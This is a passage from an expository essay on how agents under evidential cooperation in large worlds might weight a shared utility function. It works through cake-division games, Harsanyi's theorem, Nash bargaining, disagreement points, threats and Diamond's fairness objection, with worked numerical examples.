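If the cakes are indivisible, the players can use the same fractions as probabilities and draw separately for each cake. The expected utilities are still (6, 4, 2), because the values are linear and no cake's value depends on who gets the others. The actual result may be quite different, since player 2 has a 25% chance of getting nothing and player 3 has a chance of about 8%. Such deviations tend to average out if the players have a stake in many similar games. But they still have to agree on the probabilities, because the weights don't determine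 them.

### Diminishing returns and variety

The jumps disappear if each additional cake is worth less than the one before. Suppose each player's utility is the square root of her earlier formula, so player 1's is √(s + 2v). With equal weights, player 2 gets both strawberry cakes, player 1 gets 2⅔ vanilla cakes and player 3 gets 1⅓. On the original linear scale, these shares are worth (5.33, 8, 1.33), so all three players do better than without trade. Raising player 3's weight by 1% gives her only about 0.02 more of a cake.

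The players cannot assume square-root utilities just because they are convenient, though. A player with linear values is indifferent between one cake for certain and a 50% chance of two, but with a square-root utility function she would prefer the certain cake.

Diminishing returns may also conflict with additive separability. With the square roots, the value of another vanilla cake to player 3 depends on how much the others send her, so each sender has to predict what the rest will do. As Treutlein notes, separability excludes parties for whom the returns to some good diminish across the whole multiverse. It allows returns that diminish separately in each part of the multiverse. In his game with Alice and Bob, for instance, each agent gradually runs out of ways to help Bob that take few resources, regardless of what the other agent has done.

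Variety can help even when values are exactly linear. Suppose that, instead of two flavours, there are six cakes' worth of blends, spread evenly from pure strawberry to pure vanilla, and each player owns a third of every blend. Without trade, their utilities are (3, 5, 2). With weights of (1, ½, 1.64), player 2 gets all blends with less than 24% vanilla, player 1 gets those with more than 64%, and player 3 gets the rest. Everyone gains, with utilities of about (3.93, 5.24, 2.4).

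Ties now occur only for the blends exactly at 24% and 64%, which are a negligible amount of the cake. Each blend still goes entirely to one player, but the dividing lines move gradually as the weights change. Raising player 3's weight by 1% increases her share from 2.4 cakes to about 2.56, whereas with two flavours a change of that size could take her from nothing to everything.

Oesterheld suspects that, besides gains from trade, this kind of continuity is the main condition for weights to exist that benefit all parties equally. A large universe may well satisfy it, since agents in different places have different opportunities. Uncertainty about which opportunities will arise can have a similar effect, as when the players agree on weights before they learn which flavour a cake machine makes. Sandomirskiy and Segal-Halevi also cite an encouraging result by Dickerson and colleagues. If there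 are many objects with random values and each goes to whoever values it most, then very probably nobody would prefer another person's share to her own.

However, the resources must vary in how much they are worth to one party relative to another. A million worlds that contain only pure strawberry and pure vanilla would still leave one of the three players with nothing, except at exact ties. Variety makes suitable weights available, but it doesn't determine which ones to use. If the players divide the blended cakes with equal weights, player 3 still gets nothing, because at least one of the other two players values each blend at 1.75 or more, while she values every blend at 1.

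## Which weights every party could accept

Harsanyi's theorem describes a group ranking that covers every member, and it has no disagreement point to represent what each member would get without the group. A set of weights can therefore satisfy all its premises and still leave Ann worse off than if there were no group. A party to a bargain can decline, and under ECL an agent can likewise ignore the compromise and pursue her own goals.

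A compromise therefore has to meet a participation constraint, meaning that no party expects to end up below its disagreement point. Treutlein thinks this applies even to agents who start out knowing very little about ECL. They still have some beliefs, and they will stay out if they expect the trade to leave them worse off.

In *Gains from trade*, Armstrong (2013) recalls a Future of Humanity Institute project to find a single way to resolve negotiations or merge moral theories. It seemed clear that everyone should maximize a weighted sum, but every way of choosing the weights had problems.

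### The acceptable range

In the game with Alice and Bob, who have 10 and 5 units of a resource, Alice gets 15 − λ² and Bob gets 2λ if both put weight λ on Bob's utility. If each serves only their own goals, Alice gets 10 and Bob gets √10 (about 3.16). So Alice gains only if λ is below √5 (about 2.24), and Bob gains only if λ is above √10/2 (about 1.58).

| λ | Alice's utility | Bob's utility | Compared with no compromise |
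|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14 | 2 | Bob loses |
| 1.58 | 12.5 | 3.16 | Only Alice gains |
| 1.92 | 11.31 | 3.84 | Both gain |
| 2.24 | 10 | 4.47 | Only Bob gains |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | Alice loses |

All five outcomes are Pareto optimal, so efficiency doesn't help choose between them. With equal weights (λ = 1), Bob loses more than a third of what he could get on his own, although other weights would benefit both.

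The range also depends on Bob's resources. If he has r units instead of 5, it runs from √(r/2) to √r. With a hundredth of his original resources, he can expect a weight between 0.16 and 0.22, and if he has nothing, Alice loses at any positive weight. This departs in a major way from utilitarianism, which never gives people's welfare less weight because they are poor. Under ECL, the effect may be milder for individual civilizations, since one with nothing to offer can have the same values as others that do have something to offer.

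### Scaling utilities without a disagreement point

Range normalization, a common way to make utilities comparable, sets each party's worst outcome to 0 and its best to 1. Oesterheld rejects it as a basis for compromise. Suppose a compromise gives equal weight to a millionaire and a beggar with different preferences. The millionaire would devote half her resources to the beggar's wishes and get little in return, so she would have no reason to agree.

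In the game with Alice and Bob, range normalization gives λ ≈ 1.96, which both can accept. But if Bob has only 1 unit, it gives λ ≈ 1.87, and Alice can accept a λ of at most 1. At that higher weight, she would end up with about 8.25 instead of 10.

The problem remains even when agents have equal resources. Oesterheld imagines one agent who cares mostly about a state of the world that can very rarely be attained, and another who divides all states into good and bad and can usually affect which kind comes about. After range normalization, the first agent can gain only a tiny fraction of a unit of utility from most decisions, while the second has a substantial chance of gaining a whole unit, so the compromise will nearly always serve the second agent.

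Under ECL, a biased scale has a further disadvantage. If you adopt it because you know it favours you, your choice is only weak evidence about what agents who know it harms them will do. You might hope they will compromise in some other way that still benefits you. Oesterheld replies that using such tricks to exclude others is evidence that others are excluding you.

He is more hopeful about variance normalization, which scales the utility functions so that each varies equally across the possible outcomes. Treutlein reports that William MacAskill, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord showed that, under strong assumptions of ignorance, this gives all parties the same chance of changing which option wins. But Treutlein offers a counterexample in which two players each have a default action, which is best for their own values, and one alternative.

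| | Player 1's utility | Player 2's utility | Sum after normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither switches | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Only player 1 switches | −1 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Only player 2 switches | −3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| Both switch | −4 | 2 | −0.1 |

If all four outcomes are equally likely, the two players' utilities have means of −2 and 1 and the same variance. Treutlein normalizes them by subtracting each player's mean and dividing by 10. The sum of the normalized utilities is then highest when only player 1 switches, which leaves her worse off than without a compromise.

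However, player 1 never gets more than 0 in this game, so no choice of weights could benefit her. Treutlein assumes elsewhere in his model that some outcome benefits everyone, because players who can't gain have no reason to take part. His example violates that assumption. The example shows that variance normalization can recommend a compromise where none should happen, but not that the method fails where both parties could gain.

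In the game with Alice and Bob, suppose that every way of dividing Alice's resources is equally likely, and likewise for Bob's. The variance of Alice's utility is then 6.25 times that of Bob's, so equalizing the variances requires λ = √6.25 = 2.5. This weight is outside the acceptable range, and Alice gets 8.75. If Bob had 10 units like Alice, variance normalization would give λ ≈ 2.74, and both would gain. Equal voting power makes sense for a committee that decides how to use common funds, but in the original game Alice owns two thirds of the resources and can withhold them.

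### Equal gains for everyone

Oesterheld therefore takes the disagreement point into account when choosing the weights. His Assumption B requires that adopting u* give every party the same expected gain. In the simplest version, a party's gain is its expected utility if everyone adopts u* minus its expected utility without a compromise.

This still compares utilities between parties, because gains can be called equal only once each party's scale has a unit. Oesterheld points out that a poor choice of unit does less harm here than in an unweighted sum. In the next table, Bob's scale changes before the agents apply each rule. All results are given on the original scales, with Alice's utility first.

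| Bob's scale | Equal weights | Equal gains |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 14 and 2 | 10.89 and 4.05 |
| His numbers times 10 | 0 and 7.63 | 12.15 and 3.38 |
| His numbers divided by 10 | 14.99 and 0.2 | 10.13 and 4.42 |

With equal weights, changing the unit moves the outcome from one extreme to the other, and someone loses in every row. With equal gains, changing the unit affects how Alice and Bob share the benefits, but Alice always does better than 10 and Bob always does better than 3.16.

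Oesterheld considers Assumption B underspecified in other ways too, including the baseline for judging whether a party gains. An agent could compare a full compromise with none, or use her decision theory to compare what she expects if she cooperates with what she expects if she defects. These comparisons can disagree when correlations between groups are weaker than those within them, since everyone may then gain if all cooperate while each agent expects to lose by cooperating herself. Her decision depends on the second comparison, which Oesterheld admits is difficult to calculate. One could also compare the compromise with a version that leaves out one party and its utility function, which resembles how social choice theorists measure voting power.

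Oesterheld also doubts that every party should gain equally if some value systems are more common or more powerful than others. If an agent knows that someone with the same utility function has already joined, she may gain nothing extra by joining too. He suggests dividing each party's gain by a measure of the resources it invests. He mentions the Shapley value as a possible model, which credits each member with her average contribution over all the orders in which the members could have joined.

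### Weights from the Nash bargaining solution

Treutlein would instead derive the weights from the Nash bargaining solution. For Alice and Bob, the product of gains that it maximizes is

(5 − λ²)·(2λ − √10).

It is highest at λ ≈ 1.92, where Alice gets 11.31 and Bob 3.84. This matches Treutlein's figures, in which Alice spends about 8.15 units on her own goals and Bob spends about 3.15 on hers.

The solution doesn't depend on anyone's choice of utility unit. Multiplying Bob's utilities by 10 makes every product ten times as large, so the same outcome still has the largest product. Bob's weight falls to 0.192, which cancels the increase in his utilities.

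A general formula links the solution to its weights. Let xᵢ be party i's utility at the Nash solution and dᵢ its utility at the disagreement point. Suppose the parties could move a small fraction t of the way towards some other attainable outcome y. Party i's gain would change by t·(yᵢ − xᵢ), which is a proportion t·(yᵢ − xᵢ)/(xᵢ − dᵢ) of its current gain. For small changes, the proportional change in a product is the sum of the proportional changes in its factors. Since the product is already as large as possible, that sum can't be positive, and dividing by t gives

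(y1 − x1)/(x1 − d1) + ... + (yn − xn)/(xn − dn) ≤ 0.

So if each party has the weight

λᵢ = 1/(xᵢ − dᵢ),

no attainable outcome has a higher weighted sum than the Nash solution. Other outcomes may tie with it, as some do in the cake game. Alice gains 1.308 and Bob 0.681, so his weight is 1.308/0.681, or about 1.92 times hers.

With these weights, every party's weighted gain is 1, so the Nash solution satisfies Assumption B in units derived from the solution itself. Matveenko (2011), in *Bargaining Powers, a Surface of Weights*, credits Lloyd Shapley with using such weights in 1969 to link the Nash solution to both the utilitarian and egalitarian rules. But the link doesn't explain how parties would arrive at the weights.

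In the two-stage procedure Matveenko proposes, the parties first use their bargaining power to settle which lists of weights are permissible. For each concrete bargain, an arbitrator then picks a list and an outcome by a maximin criterion, based on the party that does worst. This leads to the asymmetric Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the parties' gains, each raised to a power αᵢ. The weights become αᵢ/(xᵢ − dᵢ), which gives one way to reward parties for investing more. If Alice has twice Bob's resources and therefore twice his power, λ falls from 1.92 to about 1.82.

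The main alternative is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the gain it would make if everyone served it alone. For Alice and Bob, this gives λ ≈ 2.01. Treutlein objects that the rule undercounts agents who share the same values. Suppose players 1 and 2 have the same utility function, player 3 has a different one, and cooperation produces one extra unit of utility to divide between the two functions. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each function half. Under the Nash solution, the shared function's gain appears twice in the product, so that function receives two thirds and player 3's receives one third. The Nash solution's extra weight for shared values partly addresses Oesterheld's concern about common value systems.

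### Why the weights change from one bargain to the next

Suppose Alice and Bob want one set of weights for two situations, one where Bob has 5 units of the resource and one where he has 10. The acceptable range for λ is 1.58 to 2.24 in the first situation and 2.24 to 3.16 in the second. The ranges meet only at √5, where Alice gains nothing in the first situation and Bob gains nothing in the second. If Bob had 12 units in the second situation, the ranges would not meet at all, so no fixed weights can benefit both parties in every bargain.

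The Nash solution therefore uses different weights, 1.92 with 5 units and 2.72 with 10. Its weights also change with the disagreement point. If the attainable outcomes were the same as in the original game, but Bob's utility without a compromise were 2 instead of 3.16, λ would be 1.67.

Only Harsanyi's premise of collective rationality fails, specifically the independence axiom. With a fixed disagreement point, a group could rank lotteries by the product of its members' expected gains. This ranking would satisfy Pareto indifference because it depends only on expected utilities. But it would violate independence, as the group's ranking of the concert ticket lotteries by the lower expected utility did. Suppose neither Ann nor Bob gets a ticket without an agreement. Giving one only to Ann or only to Bob then scores 0, while a coin toss between the two scores 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. If the disagreement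 point also changes, the group has no stable ranking.

In *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, Myerson (1981) approaches the same premise through rules that choose an outcome for each problem. He proves that any such rule that is Pareto optimal and satisfies a linearity condition must be utilitarian. He relates linearity to when the group evaluates outcomes. Roughly, the condition requires that if a coin toss decides which of two problems the group will face, planning before the toss gives the same expected utilities as choosing after it.

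The Nash solution fails this test. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Bob has 5 units or 10. If Alice and Bob bargain after the toss, their expected utilities are 11.96 and 4.64. If they bargain before it, they settle on λ ≈ 2.34 for both cases, and their expected utilities are 12.02 and 4.68. Both do better by bargaining before the toss because using different weights in the two cases wastes resources.

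But if Bob turns out to have 5 units, λ = 2.34 leaves Alice with 9.52, and she would rather have stayed out. Constant weights therefore cannot satisfy the participation constraint in every situation here, unless the parties commit before they know their positions. If they make a single commitment that covers all their decisions, as in Treutlein's model, Alice and Bob bargain only once. They can then use the Nash solution to choose the weights and a weighted sum to carry out the agreement.

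### What happens without a compromise

All these calculations depend on a disagreement point. ECL has no talks that could break down, so a natural choice is the outcome in which each party pursues only its own values. Treutlein notes that agents would plausibly do this if their decisions were unrelated. The 10 and 3.16 in the game with Alice and Bob come from this assumption.

A compromise that benefits every party may still be unstable, because some of the parties could do better without the rest. In one of Treutlein's examples, players 1 and 2 can each keep 3 units of utility, give 2.5 to each of the two of them, or give 2 to each of the three players. Player 3 can keep 3 or give 0.5 to each of the others. Without a compromise, everyone gets 3. The Nash solution, which maximizes the product of the players' gains regardless of who produces them, gives about 4.33 each to players 1 and 2 and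 5.67 to player 3, who keeps his 3 units and contributes nothing. Players 1 and 2 could get 5 each if they left him out.

In this case, players 1 and 2 could agree on a better outcome for themselves and leave player 3 with the 3 units he would have had anyway. In another example, such a solution doesn't exist. Players 1 and 2 each have three options:

- A private goal, worth 5 to the player who pursues it and, as a side effect, 5 to player 3.
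- A shared goal, worth 4 to each of players 1 and 2 and nothing to player 3.
- A mixed goal, worth 3 to each of players 1 and 2 and 6 to player 3.

Player 3 always adds 5 to his own utility. If everyone pursues their own values, the utilities are (5, 5, 15). Players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by choosing the shared goal, which leaves player 3 with 5. Players 1 and 2 won't accept less than 8 each. If player 3 measures his gains from the outcome without cooperation, he won't accept less than 15, so no outcome satisfies all three.

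Treutlein sees this as a strong argument against using that outcome as the disagreement point. He suggests using instead what each party could secure if the others formed whatever coalitions they liked and chose the efficient compromise that was worst for that party. In the example, that is 5 for everyone. This disagreement point does not guarantee a stable compromise, although he writes that it does. Starting from (5, 5, 5), the Nash solution is (7, 7, 11), but players 1 and 2 can get 8 each by cooperating without player 3.

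Treutlein proves that, with additively separable utilities, there is always some outcome that no coalition can improve on for all its members, provided outsiders don't respond with threats. In this example, (8, 8, 5) is such an outcome. It leaves player 3 with a third of what he would have had if nobody had cooperated.

### Threats that nobody makes

John Nash proposed another disagreement point in 1953. Each party chooses what it would do without an agreement, with the sole aim of getting a better bargain. In the game with Alice and Bob, this makes no difference, because the worst they can do to each other is to spend everything on themselves. It matters when a party can harm another's values while doing little harm to its own.

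Treutlein gives an example in which two players get (3, 3) if they follow their own interests. The efficient outcomes are (5, 2), (4, 4), (2, 5) and mixtures of neighbouring pairs. Player 2 can also take an action that changes (3, 3) to (−3, 2), which lowers her own payoff by 1 and player 1's by 6. The Nash solution is (4, 4), with equal weights, when gains are measured from (3, 3). If they are measured from (−3, 2) instead, the solution moves to (2.5, 4.75) and player 2's weight is twice player 1's. Player 1 then gets less than the 3 she would have had if both players had ignored the idea of a compromise.

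Such threats influence the result even if nobody carries them out. According to the blog post *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*, payoffs in a family of solutions that includes Nash's depend on hypothetical contests. In each contest, the players split into two coalitions, and each coalition maximizes its own utility minus the other's.

Treutlein applies bargaining theory to agents who can't communicate, and so can't bargain, because its solutions may indicate what similar agents would choose. If that justifies using the Nash solution, it might also justify using Nash's theory of threats, which has its own supporting axioms, even though these agents can't threaten each other either. Treutlein also proves that the threat-based outcome can be a dependency equilibrium, meaning there are joint beliefs under which each player does best by going along with it.

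This is weak support, since many outcomes can be dependency equilibria. The proof compares what a player gets from the compromise with the most she could get if the others carried out their threats. So player 1 would accept 2.5 if she believed that declining was evidence that player 2 would harm her. But she has little apparent reason to believe this about an agent who has sent her no demand and would lose utility by punishing her.

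Treutlein gives two further reasons for doubt: people often can't credibly commit to actions that hurt their own interests, and rational agents should arguably refuse to give in to coercion. If so, player 1 should not measure her gains from a point that player 2 chose to extort a better deal. But calling player 2's action extortion requires some other idea of what would happen by default, and in the example with the private and shared goals, the most natural default led to an unstable compromise. Treutlein thinks threats probably matter even less for ECL than for ordinary bargaining, but he leaves the choice of disagreement point open.

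## Fair chances and fair outcomes: Diamond's objection

Harsanyi's premises don't allow a group to prefer a coin toss to both possible results of the toss, but a group that ranks lotteries by the product of its members' expected gains can have this preference. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967), a comment on Harsanyi's article, objects that a fair group sometimes ought to prefer the toss.

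### One good and two equal claims

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, describe Diamond's case as a government with one indivisible good and two identical people. Suppose a council has one concert ticket, which is worth 1 to either Ann or Bob, and neither has the better claim. The council can give the ticket to Ann or toss a coin for it. With equal weights, the expected sum of utilities is 1 either way, so a council that maximizes this sum is indifferent. Yet many people think the toss is better, because it gives Bob a chance.

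Unequal weights don't make the toss the best option either. If Ann's weight is 1 and Bob's is 0.9, giving Ann the ticket scores 1, the toss scores 0.95, and giving Bob the ticket scores 0.9. Under a weighted sum, the toss can at best tie for first place.

This follows from the independence axiom. Suppose the council is indifferent between "Ann only" and "Bob only", and we mix each half and half with "Ann only". The first mixture is still "Ann only", and the second is the coin toss. By independence, the council must also be indifferent between these two mixtures, so it can't prefer the toss.

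The Pareto conditions allow the council to prefer the toss because Ann and Bob disagree. Ann would rather have the ticket outright, and Bob would rather toss for it. Giving up completeness instead of independence would not help either. Danan and colleagues showed that, under Semistrong Pareto, the utility functions of a group with incomplete preferences are still weighted sums, and no weighted sum ranks the toss above both other options.

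The objection matters in practice because most applied welfare analysis relies on Harsanyi's formula. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis*, Echenique and Valenzuela-Stookey (2024) argue that such analysis may overlook how benefits are distributed, and propose a version of utilitarianism that applies to society's choices instead of its preferences.

### Equal chances and equal outcomes

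Fairness could mean that people have equal chances (ex ante equality) or that they end up equally well off (ex post equality). McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2020), in *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility*, distinguish the two with three lotteries. The next table restates these lotteries in terms of tickets and scores them by the plain sum and by two invented rules. The equal-chances rule adds 1 to each person's expected utility and multiplies the results. The equal-outcomes rule scores each outcome by the sum of the utilities minus half the difference between them, and takes the expected score.

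| | Chance of a ticket (Ann, Bob) | Sum | Equal-chances rule | Equal-outcomes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toss: neither or both | 50%, 50% | 1 | 2.25 | 1 |
| Toss: Ann only or Bob only | 50%, 50% | 1 | 2.25 | 0.5 |
| Ann only | 100%, 0% | 1 | 2 | 0.5 |

Someone who cares about equal chances, like Diamond, prefers the second lottery to the third. Someone who cares about equal outcomes prefers the first to the second, because in the first Ann and Bob either both go to the concert or both stay at home. A weighted sum with equal weights gives all three lotteries the same value.

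Wanting equal chances and wanting equal outcomes conflict with different premises of Harsanyi's theorem. If "Ann only" and "Bob only" are equally good, preferring the toss between them to either one violates independence. Preferring the first lottery to the second violates Pareto indifference, as in the four-outcome proof. A group that wants both kinds of equality therefore has to give up both premises.

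Giving up expected utility is not enough to accommodate fairness. McCarthy and colleagues prove a version of Harsanyi's result that assumes no expected utility axioms for individuals or the group. They assume instead that two lotteries are equally good if each person has the same prospects in both, and that swapping people's positions in one branch of a lottery does not change how good it is. The first assumption makes the two tosses equally good. The second makes the toss for a single ticket as good as "Ann only", because swapping Ann and Bob in one branch turns one lottery into the other. Their approach lets a group rank outcomes that are certain by how the worst-off person fares, but even that group is indifferent between the three lotteries.

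### Harsanyi's defence of independence

One defense of the council's indifference is that exactly one person gets the ticket under either policy. If it doesn't matter who gets it, it is hard to see what flipping a coin improves.

A preference for the toss also violates stochastic dominance, a principle weaker than independence. Under stochastic dominance, two lotteries are equally good if they give the same chance of reaching every level of goodness. The toss is certain to produce an outcome as good as "Ann only", so by this principle it is no better. McCarthy and colleagues observe that axiomatic theories that weaken independence always keep stochastic dominance. Diamond's council therefore departs further from standard decision theory than most critics of expected utility do.

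In his 1975 reply to Diamond, Harsanyi doubted that lotteries promote fairness. He thought that explicit lotteries would be superfluous even if they did, because chance has already determined which position in life each person was born into. This second argument would also justify favoritism, since a council that gave every ticket to the mayor's friends could say that everyone had the same chance of being born one of them.

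Harsanyi also argued that letting artificial lotteries play a moral role leads to highly counterintuitive policies. Epstein and Segal call his arguments cogent, although they disagree with his conclusion. One difficulty arises if Ann wins the toss and the council may still choose between handing her the ticket and tossing again. It faces the same two options as before, so by the same ranking it should toss again. To avoid tossing forever, the council must treat "Ann only" after a fair toss differently from "Ann only" without one.

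### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome makes this distinction from the start in his reply to Diamond. If Bob goes without a ticket because the council never considered him, he suffers an unfairness that he would not have suffered by losing a toss. These are therefore different outcomes, even though Ann gets the ticket in both.

Suppose that Ann and Bob would each lose 0.2 units of utility if passed over without a chance. Giving either of them the ticket outright then has a total utility of 0.8, while the toss still has an expected total of 1. The toss therefore ranks higher under an equally weighted sum, and the council satisfies independence because "Ann only" now covers two outcomes, one in which Bob had a chance and one in which he didn't.

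*Social welfare functions and fairness* applies a similar idea to Harsanyi's framework by treating procedures for allocating goods as social states. The group's function is still a weighted sum of individual utility functions, but the individual functions need not be linear in the probabilities of the allocation procedures, so Diamond's criticism may not apply.

Redescribing the outcomes preserves the formula, but if we can always distinguish outcomes more finely to explain away a violation of independence, the axiom no longer rules out any preferences. We therefore need a separate account of which differences between outcomes are relevant, and unfairness is at least a plausible candidate.

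Harsanyi's theorem also requires the group to rank every lottery over the outcomes. One such lottery is a fair coin toss that might result in "Bob goes without, having had no chance". This lottery seems impossible, because the toss itself would give Bob a chance.

The redescription also works only if the unfairness is bad for Bob. If he doesn't mind how he lost and Ann doesn't mind how she won, both are indifferent between the two versions of "Ann only". By Pareto indifference, the council must be indifferent too, so it again has no reason to toss. The redescription can therefore account for complaints that people actually have, or for unfairness that makes their lives worse, but not for a purely impersonal value of fairness.

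### A group that prefers the toss

Epstein and Segal accept Diamond's judgment and give up independence for the group. They still assume that individuals maximize expected utility and that the group satisfies Strong Pareto and continuity. They add two conditions:

- Mixture symmetry: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, it doesn't matter which of them gets the larger probability in a mixture. A one-third chance of "Ann only" and a two-thirds chance of "Bob only" is as good as the reverse.
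- Randomization preference: if the group is indifferent between two lotteries, but one person prefers the first and another the second, the group prefers an even coin toss between them to either one.

They prove that a group satisfies all these conditions exactly when it ranks lotteries by a quadratic function of the individuals' expected utilities, one whose terms contain at most two utilities multiplied together. The function must increase with each person's utility, and its value must be higher halfway between any two equally good lists of utilities than at either list.

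The equal-chances rule is an example, because (1 + a)(1 + b) equals 1 + a + b + ab. If Ann gets the ticket with probability t and Bob gets it otherwise, the score is 2 + t − t². This is 2 when either person is certain to get the ticket, about 2.22 when the chances are one third and two thirds, and 2.25 when they are equal.

For two parties, the product of gains used in the Nash bargaining solution also belongs to this family, as long as both gains are positive. With three parties, the product can violate mixture symmetry. Gains of (1, 2, 2) and (4, 1, 1) both have a product of 4, but a mixture with a two-thirds chance of the first has a product of expected gains of 5.56, while one with a two-thirds chance of the second has 5.33.

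Epstein and Segal defend mixture symmetry by saying that if we judge two competing claims to be balanced, favouring one of them in the mixture would contradict that judgment. One might extend this reasoning to three equally good lotteries and require that swapping the probabilities of any two make no difference. Epstein and Segal have to reject this extension because, if the third lottery is the same as the second, the extension implies that all mixtures of the first two are equally good, so randomizing has no value. They reply that the third lottery destroys the symmetry between the other two. This reply is reasonable, but it makes mixture symmetry look less like an obvious requirement of impartiality.

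The quadratic formula also ignores equality of outcomes, because it depends only on expected utilities.

A more serious problem, which the Nash solution shares, is that choosing case by case can leave everyone worse off than planning ahead. Suppose the council can give Ann and Bob 4 units of utility each, whatever the weather. If it rains, the council can instead give Ann 10 and Bob none, and if it stays dry, it can instead give Bob 10 and Ann none. The probability of rain is 50%. Once the council knows the weather, the unequal option scores 11 under the equal-chances rule and the equal option scores 25, so Ann and Bob get 4 each. If the council had planned ahead, it would have chosen the unequal option in both cases, giving each of them an expected utility of 5. If the council maximized an equally weighted sum, it would choose the unequal option whether or not it knew the weather.

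### Geometric averages

Another rule that violates independence ranks lotteries by the geometric average of the parties' expected utilities. With equal weights, this gives the same ranking as their product. The rule's supporters don't consider the violations a defect, because a group may reasonably care how its members would fare in situations that don't occur.

Suppose Ann and Bob are a couple deciding where to live. One option is California, but they can move only if Bob gets a job there, which has a probability of 80%.

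| | Ann | Bob | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Boston | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| California if possible, otherwise Atlanta | 2.2 | 8.2 | 18.04 |
| California if possible, otherwise Boston | 2 | 8.6 | 17.2 |

California is worth 2 to Ann and 10 to Bob. If the couple had to choose between Atlanta and Boston, they would move to Boston. But when Bob has an 80% chance of getting the job in California, they plan to move to Atlanta if he doesn't get it. This violates independence, since adding the same chance of California to both options reverses their order. The couple could explain that Bob would do so well in California, the likely outcome, that Ann should have her way if they don't move there.

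If Bob can transfer utility to Ann one for one, however, they can do better. They could plan on Boston as the alternative, with Bob giving Ann 0.3 units on average out of his gains from California. Their expected utilities would be 2.3 and 8.3, so both would prefer this to the Atlanta plan.

Without compensation, the Atlanta plan may be the fairest available, but a weighted sum also selects it whenever Ann's weight is more than twice Bob's. The same weights would favour Atlanta if California were impossible, whereas the product would favour Boston. Both approaches can therefore recommend the same plan here, but they differ in how they connect choices in different situations. The couple must also keep to the plan after learning that Bob didn't get the job, even though the product would then favour Boston.

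### Giving up unanimity about lotteries

A group that cares about equal outcomes can keep independence and give up Pareto indifference. The equal-outcomes rule does this, since it assigns each outcome a score and takes the expected value. It still satisfies Strong Pareto for outcomes that are certain, because giving one person more utility always raises the score. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk list rejecting Pareto indifference and rejecting the axioms of expected utility as the two main ways to reject the theorem's premises.

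Fleurbaey argued in 2010 that the Pareto principle becomes doubtful under risk, as he and Mongin recall in their defence of Harsanyi. In the toss for one ticket, Ann and Bob both hope to win, but everyone knows that one of them will go without. Their attitudes to the toss depend on not knowing who will lose. A council that cares about how people end up might therefore refuse to treat those attitudes as decisive, even though Ann and Bob agree about the probabilities.

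But this can lead the council to override a unanimous strict preference. Suppose the alternative to tossing for one ticket is a lottery with a 40% chance of two tickets and a 60% chance of none. Ann and Bob both prefer the toss, which gives each of them a 50% chance instead of 40%. The equal-outcomes rule scores the toss 0.5 and the alternative 0.8, so the council imposes the alternative. It would do the same for any chance of two tickets above 25%.

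This approach also doesn't answer Diamond's objection. The equal-outcomes rule scores the toss for one ticket the same as "Ann only", because one person goes without in either case.

### Coin tosses between self-interested parties

Parties to a bargain have no reason to accept the equal-outcomes rule unless they value equality themselves. An agent who wants paperclips doesn't care whether another agent fails when she does. If a party values equal outcomes, its utility function already includes this, and the compromise can count it like any other goal. Overriding a unanimous preference for the sake of equality would give the parties a reason to bargain without the rule.

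But Diamond's coin can be useful to such parties even if none of them cares about fairness. *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* gives an example with two AIs, one that wants paperclips and one that wants staples. Each gets a utility of 1 if at least 60% of the accessible universe becomes its favourite item, and 0 otherwise. At most one can succeed, and they could both fail, for example by fighting a destructive war or by converting half of the universe each.

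Suppose the AIs consider handing their resources to a new AI that maximizes the sum of their utilities. This AI would pursue whichever goal had the higher chance of success, even if the difference was tiny. If it had a 0.95 probability of succeeding at making paperclips and a 0.94 probability of succeeding at making staples, it would make only paperclips. The staple AI would then have no chance of getting staples, so it would refuse to merge.

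They can solve this problem by tossing a coin and then building an AI that pursues the winner's goal. The paperclip AI's chance of success is then 0.475 and the staple AI's is 0.47. If each would have a 30% chance in a war, both gain from the agreement. The coin does not have to be fair, since both would accept any probability between about 32% and 68% that paperclips win. If each had a 45% chance in a war, the acceptable range would shrink to between about 47% and 52%. The toss is nearly even in that case because each side could do almost as well by fighting, not because of a principle of equal treatment.

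The agreement is also compatible with a weighted sum. If the weights are 0.94 for the paperclip AI and 0.95 for the staple AI, both goals have the same weighted value, and so does every lottery between them. The parties don't need a group preference for randomizing, because each can compare its own expected utility from the tied options with what it would get without an agreement. They still have to choose one of the tied options, as in the cake game.

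### Dividing many cases instead of tossing a coin

If the parties face many similar choices and their values are additive, they can divide the cases between them instead of tossing a coin. Suppose there are a thousand worlds, each with one indivisible good that is worth 1 to whichever of Ann and Bob gets it. They could toss a single coin for all the goods, toss a separate coin in each world, or assign 500 worlds to each person. All three methods give each of them an expected utility of 500.

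With a single coin, one person gets everything. With separate coins, each person's total has a standard deviation of about 16, so both almost certainly get between 450 and 550. With a fixed division, each gets exactly 500. Ann and Bob are indifferent between these methods if their utility is linear in the number of goods, but separate coins don't require distant agents to observe the same toss.

Dividing the worlds can also be more efficient than tossing coins. Suppose that in half of the worlds the good is worth 1.2 to Ann and 1 to Bob, and in the other half these values are reversed. Tossing a separate coin for each good gives each person an expected utility of 550. If each good goes to whoever values it more, both get 600. Maximizing an equally weighted sum of their utilities produces this division without ties or randomization.

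This works only if the value of one case doesn't depend on the others. The paperclip and staple AIs would both get nothing from an even split, because each needs 60% of the universe. Separate coin tosses in many places would almost certainly fail in the same way, since each AI would win about half of them, so these two AIs need a single toss that settles every place at once.

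## Choosing weights from behind a veil of ignorance

Bargainers who know what they want and what they own will only accept weights that leave them better off. In 1953, two years before the aggregation theorem, Harsanyi published an argument about someone who doesn't know what position in society she will have. That argument also leads to a weighted sum of utilities, but the weights are probabilities. Oesterheld applies a similar idea to ECL, arguing that agents should keep the weights they would have chosen before learning their circumstances, even if those weights turn out badly for them.

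### An equal chance of being anyone

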